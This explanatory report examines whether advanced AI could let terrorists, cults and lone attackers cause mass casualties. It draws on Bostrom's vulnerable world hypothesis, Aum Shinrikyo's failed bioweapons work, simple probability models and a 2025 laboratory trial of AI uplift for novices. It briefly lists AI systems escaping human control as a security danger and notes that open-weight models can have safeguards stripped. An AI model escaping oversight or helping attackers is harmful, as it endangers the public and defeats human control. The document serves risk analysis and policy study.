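# Non-state actors and the spread of advanced AI: why dangerous capabilities may become harder to secure

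## What is the worry about non-state actors and advanced AI, and where did it come from?

A non-state actor is a person or group acting outside a government, such as a lone attacker, a terrorist or militant group, or a criminal gang. The worry is that artificial intelligence (AI) could give such actors destructive abilities that once required the resources of a state or a large organisation, chiefly in cyberattack and biology. AI is also software, so unlike plutonium, it can be copied and sent over the internet.

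People who study the problem call the spread of a dangerous capability to new actors "proliferation", a term borrowed from arms control. They also describe much of AI as "dual-use", meaning that it can be used for good or harm. Drug discovery is the standard example, because the skills that help a chemist find a medicine overlap with skills that could do harm.

### Who the actors are

In 2004 the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state actors. The council wanted a term broader than "terrorist". According to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*, "non-state actor" covers any "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State".

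The term "non-state actors" covers people with very little in common. A lone individual has only one person's skill, savings and time, but also has no accomplices who might reveal the plan. Terrorist and militant groups can divide the work and raise money for a political or religious cause, and a few have sought weapons of mass destruction. Criminals mostly want money, and most would earn nothing from a catastrophe, although an extortionist can profit from threatening one. State-sponsored groups may be formally separate from a government but use its funds, training and protection, so their capabilities are a poor guide to what an unsupported group could do.

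AI companies are often vague about which of these people they have in mind. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compared the safety policies of twelve developers. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert". Magic, a small AI company, is far more specific about cyberattacks. It describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million to spend on compute (the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models). Cohere, Naver and Nvidia do not describe an attacker.

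If a company finds that its model gives a novice no useful help, it still doesn't know whether the model would help a five-person group with a trained microbiologist and a year to spare. Zhang therefore proposes replacing vague descriptions of hypothetical attackers with six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. RAND, an American policy research organisation, had already described people who might steal an AI model in a similar way, using a five-step scale that runs from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable cyber institutions. The second step is one person who is proficient in information security, with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment.

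### Joy's essay and the power of knowledge alone

The general worry predates chatbots. In April 2000, *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) compared twentieth-century weapons with the technologies he expected in the twenty-first century. Building a nuclear weapon had required closely guarded information and raw materials that were almost impossible to get, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither large facilities nor rare materials: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and expected it to empower extreme individuals.

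Joy thought two things would make matters worse. Engineered organisms and tiny machines might copy themselves, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. And governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, while companies were developing the new technologies for profit and under competitive pressure. He also had in mind Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with home-made bombs over seventeen years. Joy thought it lucky that Kaczynski had trained as a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist.

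The essay's forecasts have a mixed record. Joy thought the breakthrough behind molecular "assemblers", machines that build things atom by atom, was quite likely within twenty years, but it did not come. He wrote about intelligent machines mostly as a species that might replace humanity, and the idea of AI as an attacker's assistant came from later writers. His contrast between materials and knowledge has held up better, but the claim that "knowledge alone" is enough is the weakest point in his argument. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. If a dangerous task depends on tacit knowledge, someone who has read everything written about it can still fail.

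### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

Nineteen years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the worry more carefully in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and some glass had been enough.

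Bostrom then imagines Szilard trying to contain the discovery and failing each time. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, Szilard has to tell them why, which spreads the secret. When the government bans nuclear physics, expelled students try to guess the reason, and some guess right. Confiscating the ingredients would mean taking glass and batteries away from everyone. In his view, humanity escaped this because nuclear weapons happened to be difficult to make, which nobody had known in advance.

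He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three parts:

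- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

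The hypothesis covers several kinds of danger, including arms races between states. The one that concerns non-state actors is the "Type-1 vulnerability", a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will probably use it to cause devastation. The harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to qualify. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device. If the same effort could release a disease that killed billions, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

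The more people who are able to carry out an attack, the more likely it is that at least one of them will want to. If N people have the means and each independently has a probability p of wanting to attack, the expected number of attackers is N × p, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose, purely for illustration, that p is one in a million. With 1,000 capable people, the chance of at least one attacker is about 0.1 per cent. With ten million, the expected number of attackers is ten, and the chance of having none is roughly 1 in 22,000. The risk rises because more people have access, even though nobody has become more malicious. This calculation assumes that capable people are as likely as anyone else to want destruction. That may have been false when capability required years of training inside institutions, where colleagues and supervisors could notice something wrong.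 A tool that made the training unnecessary would also remove that safeguard.

Bostrom says it is an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Much of the resistance to the hypothesis comes from the remedy he describes. He writes that a general defence against black balls of this kind would require real-time surveillance of the entire world.

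The economist Robin Hanson was unconvinced. In a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he noted that many people in technology were warning that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs, hacking and other means, but wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He also feared that planning around very unlikely, extreme scenarios would produce bad policy. His objection about data is a serious problem for anyone who says the world has already been growing more vulnerable, but it is weaker against Bostrom, whose hypothesis concerns a discovery nobody has made yet. For the same reason, past data can hardly count against Bostrom's hypothesis, which is a good reason to look for narrower claims that evidence could refute.

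### RAND's "malicious mentor"

By 2025 the discussion had turned to AI itself. That March, Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks, testified before a United States Senate subcommittee, drawing on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, set out these dangers:

1. Wonder weapons: one country suddenly gains a decisive advantage, such as a cyber strike that leaves its enemy unable to strike back.
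2. Systemic shifts: AI changes the balance of power between states, to the benefit of those that adopt it well.
3. Empowered nonexperts: AI helps people without training to develop dangerous weapons.
4. Artificial entities: AI systems act with enough independence to escape human control.
5. Instability: the race to build the technology itself pushes rivals towards conflict.

Most of the list concerns states or the AI systems themselves. It covers non-state actors mainly under the heading of empowered nonexperts, where Mitre describes AI as a possible "malicious mentor" that explains the specific steps towards a weapon and puts them in context. An AI model differs from a library or a search engine because a person can describe what went wrong and ask what to try next. In principle, the model's answers could supply some of the guidance that people otherwise get from an experienced colleague.

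Mitre cautioned that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building it. But he added that other technologies are lowering the practical barriers, and that AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line, might do some of the work. The gap between knowing and building depends on the weapon. It is narrow for malware (harmful software), Mitre's own example, because the product is itself code, whereas in biology somebody still has to do the laboratory work.

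The testimony is a short argument with no measurements. Brent and McKelvey (2025), also at RAND, soon went further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, where they argued that existing models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

### What models can do, and why the definition of AGI matters little

Mitre framed all five problems around artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across "a wide variety" of intellectual tasks. The definition is disputed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) requires human-level ability across all or almost all of them, so a system could meet Mitre's definition but not the report's. At a meeting in the US Capitol in September 2025, recorded in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global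 Risks* (2026), one speaker defined AGI as millions of programmers limited only by computing power, and another as a system that can "automate the process of automation".

The argument about non-state actors depends on whether a model helps with particular dangerous tasks, not on how AGI is defined. AI abilities develop unevenly. Bengio and colleagues describe AI performance as "jagged", with systems that handle expert-level science questions but miscount the objects in a picture. Such a model might fail every proposed test for AGI and still greatly help a hacker. Participants at the Capitol meeting mostly agreed that the risks grow with reasoning ability and autonomy rather than starting at a single milestone. The definition does matter for how governments react. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran policy exercises in which participants who saw AGI as a prize for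 whoever reached it first wanted a more aggressive American response.

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. As of December 2026, the strongest general-purpose models, known as frontier models, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

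### Three claims to test

"AI will empower terrorists" is too loose a statement to check. It bundles together three claims, and each could be false while the others are true:

- Capability: AI raises what small groups can do.
- Spread: that ability reaches them.
- Defence: protections do not keep pace.

Researchers test the capability claim by measuring uplift, which is how much better someone does at a task with AI than with other available resources, usually the internet. They make this comparison because a correct answer from a model adds little if a search engine would have found it. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards (training, filters and account checks meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests) because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological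 weapons. The developers' caution is ambiguous evidence so far, because failing to rule out such help does not show that it happens.

How easily advanced AI capabilities spread depends on who holds a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. Users reach a closed model only through a service that its developer can monitor, restrict or withdraw. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download, so anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Capabilities can also spread through theft, or through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If the lag is that short, restricting a closed model delays the spread of its capabilities but does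 not prevent it.

Evidence on the defence claim is the hardest to gather, since dual-use tools help both sides. A model that finds a flaw in a program can help a thief exploit it or a company fix it. Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one success while a defender must guard every route, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards an advantage for attackers, at least in the short term. But Bostrom allows that a vulnerability can close again once protective technology becomes good and cheap enough. Which side benefits more may well differ between fields, because a company can sometimes repair software within days, while a new vaccine has to be developed, manufactured and given to people.

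None of the three claims is about motive. Yet Bostrom's argument holds only if at least a tiny fraction of people want to cause mass destruction, try to do so, and are held back mainly by a lack of means.

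## Why have small groups rarely caused mass casualties, and what could AI change?

Some groups have had the motive that Bostrom's argument requires, and a few also had money and scientists, but none has come close to killing on the scale he describes. People who doubt that AI will empower terrorists usually begin with these failures, most often those of Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda.

### The record since the 1990s

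Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese apocalyptic cult whose tens of thousands of followers donated hundreds of millions of dollars. It recruited scientists from among the country's best graduates, and in the early 1990s it set out to make biological weapons. In *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, Bleek describes this as the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme ever uncovered. The programme failed repeatedly, but this did not deter the cult.

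Aum had more success with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995, its members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway. The terrorism analyst Peter Bergen, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point, puts the dead at 13, while a commentary in Breaking Defense (2026) gives 19. Either toll is low for a nerve agent released in crowded, enclosed trains, and Bergen prefers to call Aum's sarin a weapon of mass disruption rather than mass destruction.

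Al-Qaeda got less far. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, Osama bin Laden met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a scientist who had lost his post in Pakistan's nuclear programme because of his militant views. Mahmood showed him a sketch of a nuclear bomb. Bin Laden boasted that he already had the material for one, but Bergen thinks he had very likely bought radioactive waste. Harmouch (2025), in *The Washington Quarterly*, finds that recent al-Qaeda publications still express a resolve to acquire such weapons, nearly three decades on.

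The groups that grew out of al-Qaeda did use chemical weapons, but crude ones. Its Iraqi branch set off a series of chemical bombs in 2006 and 2007. Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against the bombers, told Bergen that victims were dying from the blast, not the chemical. The Islamic State later had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, but its more ambitious chemical programme, between 2015 and 2017, still produced only low-grade material. Bergen also lists three would-be poisoners, in Britain, Germany and India, none of whom used the toxin they were after.

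The anthrax letters of October 2001, which killed five people in the United States, are hard to classify as a non-state attack. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher who worked for the US government and had access to its secure laboratories. Legally he was acting outside the state, but his skills and materials came from it. At the time, the letters looked like proof that terrorists now had biological weapons, because they came weeks after 9/11 and contained Islamist slogans.

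Fear of these attacks far exceeded the attacks themselves. Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit, and in March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because officials believed that Saddam Hussein might give weapons of mass destruction to al-Qaeda. He had no such weapons. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. They also helped to bring together former officials of Saddam's regime and the al-Qaeda members who went on to build the chemical bombs. The Iraq war shows that overestimating a threat is not always safer than underestimating it.

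*The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (Lawson, 2026) argues that stories of technological doom helped distract the United States from Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s, and that stories of AI doom are now doing the same. *Possible Is Not Plausible* (Arnold and Mauroni, 2026) argues that nightmare scenarios have come to dominate policy on unconventional weapons in general.

Bergen documented the hype, but he now thinks that AI and synthetic biology may make the danger real. He finds the current warnings more believable because they come from the leaders of AI companies rather than from politicians. This is a poor reason, since company leaders can also gain from making their products sound powerful, and an unexpected source doesn't make a warning any truer. It counts for something that, as the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes, risk teams at government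 AI institutes now join the developers in treating a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern. But the better question is whether AI changes whatever made the earlier groups fail.

A short run of failures also gives only limited reassurance. Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts to make and spread biological weapons of the kind Aum attempted, the other being the anthrax letters. Even if there had been ten serious programmes, each with a 26 per cent chance of success, all ten would fail about one time in twenty (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Ten failures would therefore suggest that success is not easy, but they would still be compatible with a fairly high success rate.

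### What held them back

Lack of intent is a barrier to mass-casualty attacks that discussions of technology tend to overlook. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year. Far more people have advanced training in biology now than in 2001, yet that year's anthrax letters remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that people with the skills to carry out such an attack do not necessarily want to. Even violent groups often have reasons to hold back. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, note that groups with close ties to a local population depend on it for recruits and money, and indiscriminate killing would put both at risk.

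Those who do want to kill many people usually have an easier way, such as a gun or a vehicle. Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot dead 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016. That is about ten times as many as were killed by Ivins, one of the leading specialists in his field. On New Year's Day 2025, an Islamic State supporter killed 14 people in New Orleans with a truck. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, writing in CTC Sentinel in May 2026, found limited evidence that generative AI alters the nature of terrorism, though it can make some of the work more efficient. They think terrorists favour technology that is accessible and reliable, which exotic weapons are not.

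A general lack of education does not explain why small groups have rarely caused mass casualties. In 2006, Bergen and Swati Pandey looked at 79 jihadists behind five major attacks on Western targets. All the masterminds had university degrees. More than half of the group had attended university, and more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject, most often engineering. Militant groups can therefore recruit clever people with technical training, but that training is rarely in the relevant fields, such as microbiology.

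Complicated projects are hard to keep secret because they need several kinds of specialist, and every extra member might talk, get caught or have second thoughts. Working slowly also gives the police more time to discover the project, but rushing leads to mistakes.

Materials matter more for some weapons than for others. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the US National Academies, which concluded that terrorists could carry out a nuclear attack only if a state was complicit, or if a state or its controls had failed. Advice from a chatbot doesn't remove that requirement. Using Aum as its main example, the online essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that AI should matter most for weapons for which expertise is the main obstacle, and it includes biological weapons among them.

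### Did Aum fail because biology is too hard?

Aum's failure to make a working biological weapon can be read as reassuring. The cult had money, facilities, scientifically educated members and a leader who wanted mass death. On this reading, if Aum couldn't do it, other private groups probably couldn't either.

In November 2026 the researchers Marshall and Juelich disputed this reasoning in the magazine *War on the Rocks*. According to Vladimir Ovchinsky (2026), in *ИИ и биотерроризм* ("AI and Bioterrorism"), a Russian retelling of their article, they accept that the science posed real obstacles but object to the phrase "they had biologists and still failed". Seiichi Endo, who ran the cult's biological programme, had studied veterinary medicine and begun a doctorate in virology without finishing it. He probably had general laboratory skills, but his training had not given him deep knowledge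 of the organisms the cult was trying to use, and it did not cover production or engineering.

Drawing on research by Richard Danzig and colleagues and on interviews with former members, Marshall and Juelich also argue that Aum made poor use of the knowledge it had. Secrecy kept people with useful knowledge away from problems they might have solved. The hierarchy gave technical decisions to people who could not judge them. Competition for favour rewarded members for pushing projects forward without proper tests. Endo gave important jobs to members with no training in biology. Because buying a piece of commercial equipment would have meant a two-month wait, the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, ordered his followers to build their own, which kept breaking down.

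Al-Qaeda had a similar problem. Its leaders hoped that recruiting one specialist would give them a biological programme quickly and cheaply. The microbiologist they found, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, complained that he lacked staff, resources and time, and he was unwilling to do any laboratory work himself.

This is a good correction to the simplistic version of the Aum argument. Organisations have expertise to varying degrees, and Aum's failure is weaker evidence about the difficulty of the science than it first appears. But there are two problems with taking this correction much further.

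One problem is hindsight, which makes almost any failed project look badly run, and there is no successful group of the same kind to compare Aum with. The closest comparison is the cult's own chemical programme, which had the same leader, secrecy and haste but still produced a weapon that killed people. This suggests that bad management alone did not make the biological work fail, and that the difference was either how well the cult's expertise matched each subject or how difficult the subject was.

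Aum's faults may also be typical of groups with its aims. An illegal project has to be secretive and usually has to hurry, and a group that wants to end the world may well have a leader who does not listen to specialists. If so, the next such group will have many of the same defects, and the organisational explanation of Aum's failure becomes almost as reassuring as the scientific one. It stops being reassuring only if something can make up for bad organisation, which Marshall and Juelich think AI might do.

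Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that specialists rely too heavily on the idea that novices lack practical skill. They belong to a group of scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, and they think basic laboratory skills are not much of a barrier. Endo was no novice in the laboratory and still failed, so a lack of basic skill was not what stopped Aum, though having it was evidently not enough.

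### Advice, labour and coordination

AI could lower these barriers. In CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the political scientist Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V.S. Subrahmanian write that it lets small groups and individuals do tasks that used to take more people, expertise, time and money. They also describe terrorists as capable adopters of technology rather than pioneers. AI could help such people by providing advice, labour and coordination. The evidence is strongest for advice, weaker for labour and weakest for coordination.

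Advice is the most familiar role, and the one Mitre had in mind with the "malicious mentor". Every conversation with a human mentor risks discovery. Kempkey and colleagues argue that AI combines the flexibility of a mentor with the privacy of working alone. A biological programme also draws on several sciences and on engineering. Hardly anyone has mastered all of these fields, but a general-purpose model covers each at least in part. For a group in Aum's position, this might have filled the gaps in expertise around Endo.

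Someone who asks a closed model for help instead of recruiting an accomplice avoids the risk that the accomplice will talk, but the company that runs the model can read the conversation and call the police. If they run an open-weight model on a private computer, no company sees the conversation.

Kempkey and colleagues point out that bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without producing a surge of sophisticated attacks, because carrying out an attack remained difficult. In biology, researchers have begun to measure how much uplift AI gives.

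AI's ability to supply labour is newer. An agent can carry a job through several stages without passing it between specialists, and can quickly try again after a failure. This could remove much of the need for a skilled team in cyberattacks, but agents can do less in the physical world. They have designed and run chemistry experiments with robotic equipment in research laboratories, but a terrorist would need access to such equipment. Kempkey and colleagues judge that agents cannot by themselves get past the screening of chemical purchases or robust physical security, and that they help least at the stage of using a weapon.

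AI's effect on coordination is the most speculative. A small group could use AI for planning and record-keeping instead of adding people, which could make its plot much easier to keep secret. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each member independently has a 10 per cent chance per year of exposing the plot. A ten-person plot would then have a 35 per cent chance of lasting a year undetected (0.9^10), compared with 81 per cent for a two-person plot (0.9^2).

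AI might also help separate groups find each other and work together. Kempkey and colleagues compare this with Iran's network of allied militias, which took four decades of training and funding to build. But they have seen no partnership that could not have existed without AI, and distrust between armed groups is not a technical problem. There is a little more evidence about the use of AI within a single group. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram has already worked AI into its combat and daily operations. It is less clear whether AI would have helped Aum, since Asahara could have ignored a model's advice to wait two months for the proper equipment.

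### A simple model

To see how these changes would combine, it helps to write the number of successful attacks per year as a product:

successful attacks per year = people able × share willing × attempts per year × chance of success

"Attempts per year" means attempts by each person who is both able and willing. The numbers that follow are invented to show how the formula behaves and are not estimates of how likely an attack is.

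In a hypothetical world, 10,000 people are able to attempt some very destructive attack. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of being willing, so there are 0.01 willing people on average. A willing person makes one attempt per decade, and each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success. That gives 0.00005 successful attacks a year, or one every 20,000 years. People in this world could easily conclude that such attacks are impossible.

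If AI raised the number of able people to 10 million and nothing else changed, the expected number who are also willing would rise from 0.01 to ten. Together they would make one attempt a year, and the expected number of successes would rise to 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. If attacks happen independently, the chance of at least one successful attack in a decade would rise from 0.05 per cent to about 39 per cent.

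The obvious objection is that the newcomers would be less skilled. Someone who depends on a chatbot will surely make more mistakes than someone with ten years of training. So cut the chance of success by a factor of ten, to 0.5 per cent. The result falls to 0.005 a year, one every 200 years. That is a tenth of the previous figure, but still 100 times the starting point instead of 1,000 times. (Leaving the original 10,000 at their old 5 per cent makes almost no difference, because there are so few of them.)

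| Invented case | People able | Chance of success | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10,000 | 5% | 0.00005 |
| Many more people, equally skilled | 10 million | 5% | 0.05 |
| Many more people, less skilled | 10 million | 0.5% | 0.005 |

The objection is sound, but it cancels the growth in numbers only if the newcomers succeed just once in 20,000 attempts. A sceptic might reply that people with such low odds should never have been counted as "able". The main disagreement is therefore about how skill declines from experts to novices. If it declines gradually, a modest amount of help adds a great many people who each have a small chance of success. If it drops sharply at a stage that AI cannot help with, the number able stays close to 10,000 instead of rising to 10 million.

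The other terms may also change. Agents that save time would raise the number of attempts. The share who are willing could rise or fall. Long training may have filtered out some dangerous people, but those most drawn to mass killing may be the least able to follow a demanding plan, even with help. The formula treats its terms as independent, but a successful attack would change policing, access to materials and probably the number of imitators.

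### Why the number of steps matters

The formula combines everything difficult about an attack into one "chance of success". Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, split that chance into steps to examine whether the greater biological risk comes from the many people with few resources or the few actors with a lot. In their model, an actor has to pass each of N independent steps between forming the intent and causing a biological event. Power follows a power-law distribution, so there are many weak actors and very few strong ones. The chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, staying low for weak actors, climbing steeply in the middle and levelling off near certainty.

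They found that if an event did occur, a powerful actor would most likely be responsible, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly overtake stronger ones as the likely source.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. In it, 10,000 weak actors each have a 30 per cent chance of passing each step, and 10 strong actors each have a 90 per cent chance. Every actor tries once.

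| Steps required | Expected successes by the 10,000 weak actors | Expected successes by the 10 strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 81 | 6.6 |

An actor must succeed at every step, so the probabilities multiply, and a small disadvantage at each step becomes an enormous one over ten steps. With fewer steps, the disadvantage shrinks fast, until the weaker actors' greater numbers outweigh it. Here, that happens when the chain shortens from seven steps to six. Removing steps barely changes the strong actors' chances, because they were already likely to succeed.

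AI could have the same effect without removing any steps. If it doubled the weak actors' chance of success at each of ten steps, from 30 to 60 per cent, their chance of completing all ten would rise 1,024-fold. This is why help that looks modest at each step is still a reason to worry.

The same mathematics also gives equally good reason for calm. Suppose AI made success certain at nine of the ten steps but didn't help with the other, which novices complete 1 per cent of the time. Their overall chance of success could never exceed 1 per cent, however good the models became. A single hard step that AI doesn't make easier can therefore keep the overall chance low, which makes it the most important step for defenders to protect. Whether such a step exists depends on the kind of weapon. For nuclear weapons, it is clearly obtaining the fissile material.

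Real attackers also get more than one try. Trying again helps a lot if earlier attempts failed by chance, but hardly at all if the same fault ruins every attempt. Such a fault seems to be the more likely explanation for Aum's repeated failures. Advice that identified it would have helped the cult more than another ten attempts.

### More attackers or worse attacks

So far every success has counted the same. Kempkey and colleagues use a model with three terms that adds what is missing:

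expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

Their attempt rate combines the first three terms of the earlier formula, and severity is the amount of harm when an attack succeeds. Treating severity separately shows that "AI empowers terrorists" can mean either that many more people might become able to do familiar kinds of harm, such as a bombing or a fraud, or that a few already skilled people might become able to do something worse than any private group has managed before.

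Bergen gives an example relevant to the second possibility. In August 2026, Stanford scientists announced that they had made 16 new viruses designed by an AI program. The viruses were harmless to people and could be used to kill disease-causing bacteria. Such work still needs special laboratories and would not help a novice, but it might considerably help a trained scientist like Ivins who wanted to cause harm.

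Kempkey and colleagues judged whether each of three routes would raise each term, first in the near future and then as AI advances. In the first route, fighters learn practical skills in war zones and carry them elsewhere. AI skills might one day spread the same way, but so far fighters have carried only ordinary human know-how.

| Route | More attempts | More success | Greater severity | Confidence |
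|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills carried out of war zones | Unlikely, and still unlikely later | Likely, later highly likely | Unlikely, later a realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI help with planning | Realistic possibility, later likely | Realistic possibility, later likely | Unlikely, later a realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI help with coordination | Unlikely, later a realistic possibility | Unlikely, later a realistic possibility | Unlikely, later a realistic possibility | Low |

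The wording comes from a scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which "a realistic possibility" means slightly less than even odds. The table's entries give the authors' confidence that a term will rise at all, so a "likely" increase could be tiny. These judgements are drawn from case studies and other people's research, and all of them assume that armed groups obtain capable AI. The authors are least confident that severity will rise, though they add that biology could prove them wrong.

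Severity can also outweigh the other two terms. In the invented example, an attack that succeeds 0.05 times a year and kills ten people causes half a death a year on average. One that succeeds 0.00005 times a year and kills a million causes 50. The second attack is a thousand times rarer but causes a hundred times as many deaths on average. However, that average comes from multiplying a probability nobody can observe by an imagined death toll, and Hanson feared that this kind of reasoning would lead to bad policy.

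The commentary in Breaking Defense argues that American AI companies have concentrated on weapons of mass destruction, and that they and the government risk missing more probable dangers. That is a fair criticism of how people divide their attention, but a rarer danger is not necessarily a small one. The two also require different evidence. Analysts can count bombings and frauds and see whether AI is involved in more of them each year. Researchers cannot wait for a series of catastrophes to estimate their rate, so they have to study the steps that lead up to one and test whether people with AI get further than people without it.

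## How much does AI help people carry out dangerous work in biology?

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest test of this kind in a real laboratory, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It gave one group of novices access to the internet and another group access to both the internet and the best AI models then available. Both groups then attempted demanding laboratory work. The group with AI was no more likely to finish, and specialists still disagree about why. Some think the novices lacked manual skill, which a chatbot cannot supply, while others think the models gave bad advice, in which case newer models should help more.

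### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

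The participants then had eight weeks, working four hours a day, to attempt five tasks. Three of them, the core tasks, together model the work of rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions and no teaching apart from safety training. People worked alone and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues had registered their main measure of success in advance, so they could not switch afterwards to one that made the results look better.

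Four of the 77 AI users completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 internet users (6.6 per cent). The AI group usually did better on individual tasks, most clearly at growing human cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. That gap just missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, but excluding the others makes the two groups less comparable.

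AI users also tended to get further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models seem to have helped modestly at almost every stage, but not enough for more people to finish the tasks.

### What nine completions can show

Only nine of the 153 people finished, which is too few to tell a small effect from none. If one more AI user and one fewer internet user had finished, the AI group would have had the higher success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, a gap that a trial of this size would very probably have detected. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about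 12 per cent.

The result is much better evidence against a very large effect. If AI had raised the success rate to 40 per cent, about 31 of the 77 AI users should have finished, but only four did.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Under the model, the probability of at least some benefit is 85.5 per cent. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

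In the internet group, five people with almost no laboratory experience, no teacher and no AI completed the core tasks in eight weeks of half days. Ability evidently falls steeply from expert to novice, but not to zero. This does not mean that one novice in fifteen could rebuild a virus, because Active Site gave participants a working laboratory, simplified some of the tasks and never asked anyone to combine them into one continuous project. In other ways the trial was harder than real life, because participants could not study at home and had to stop after eight weeks.

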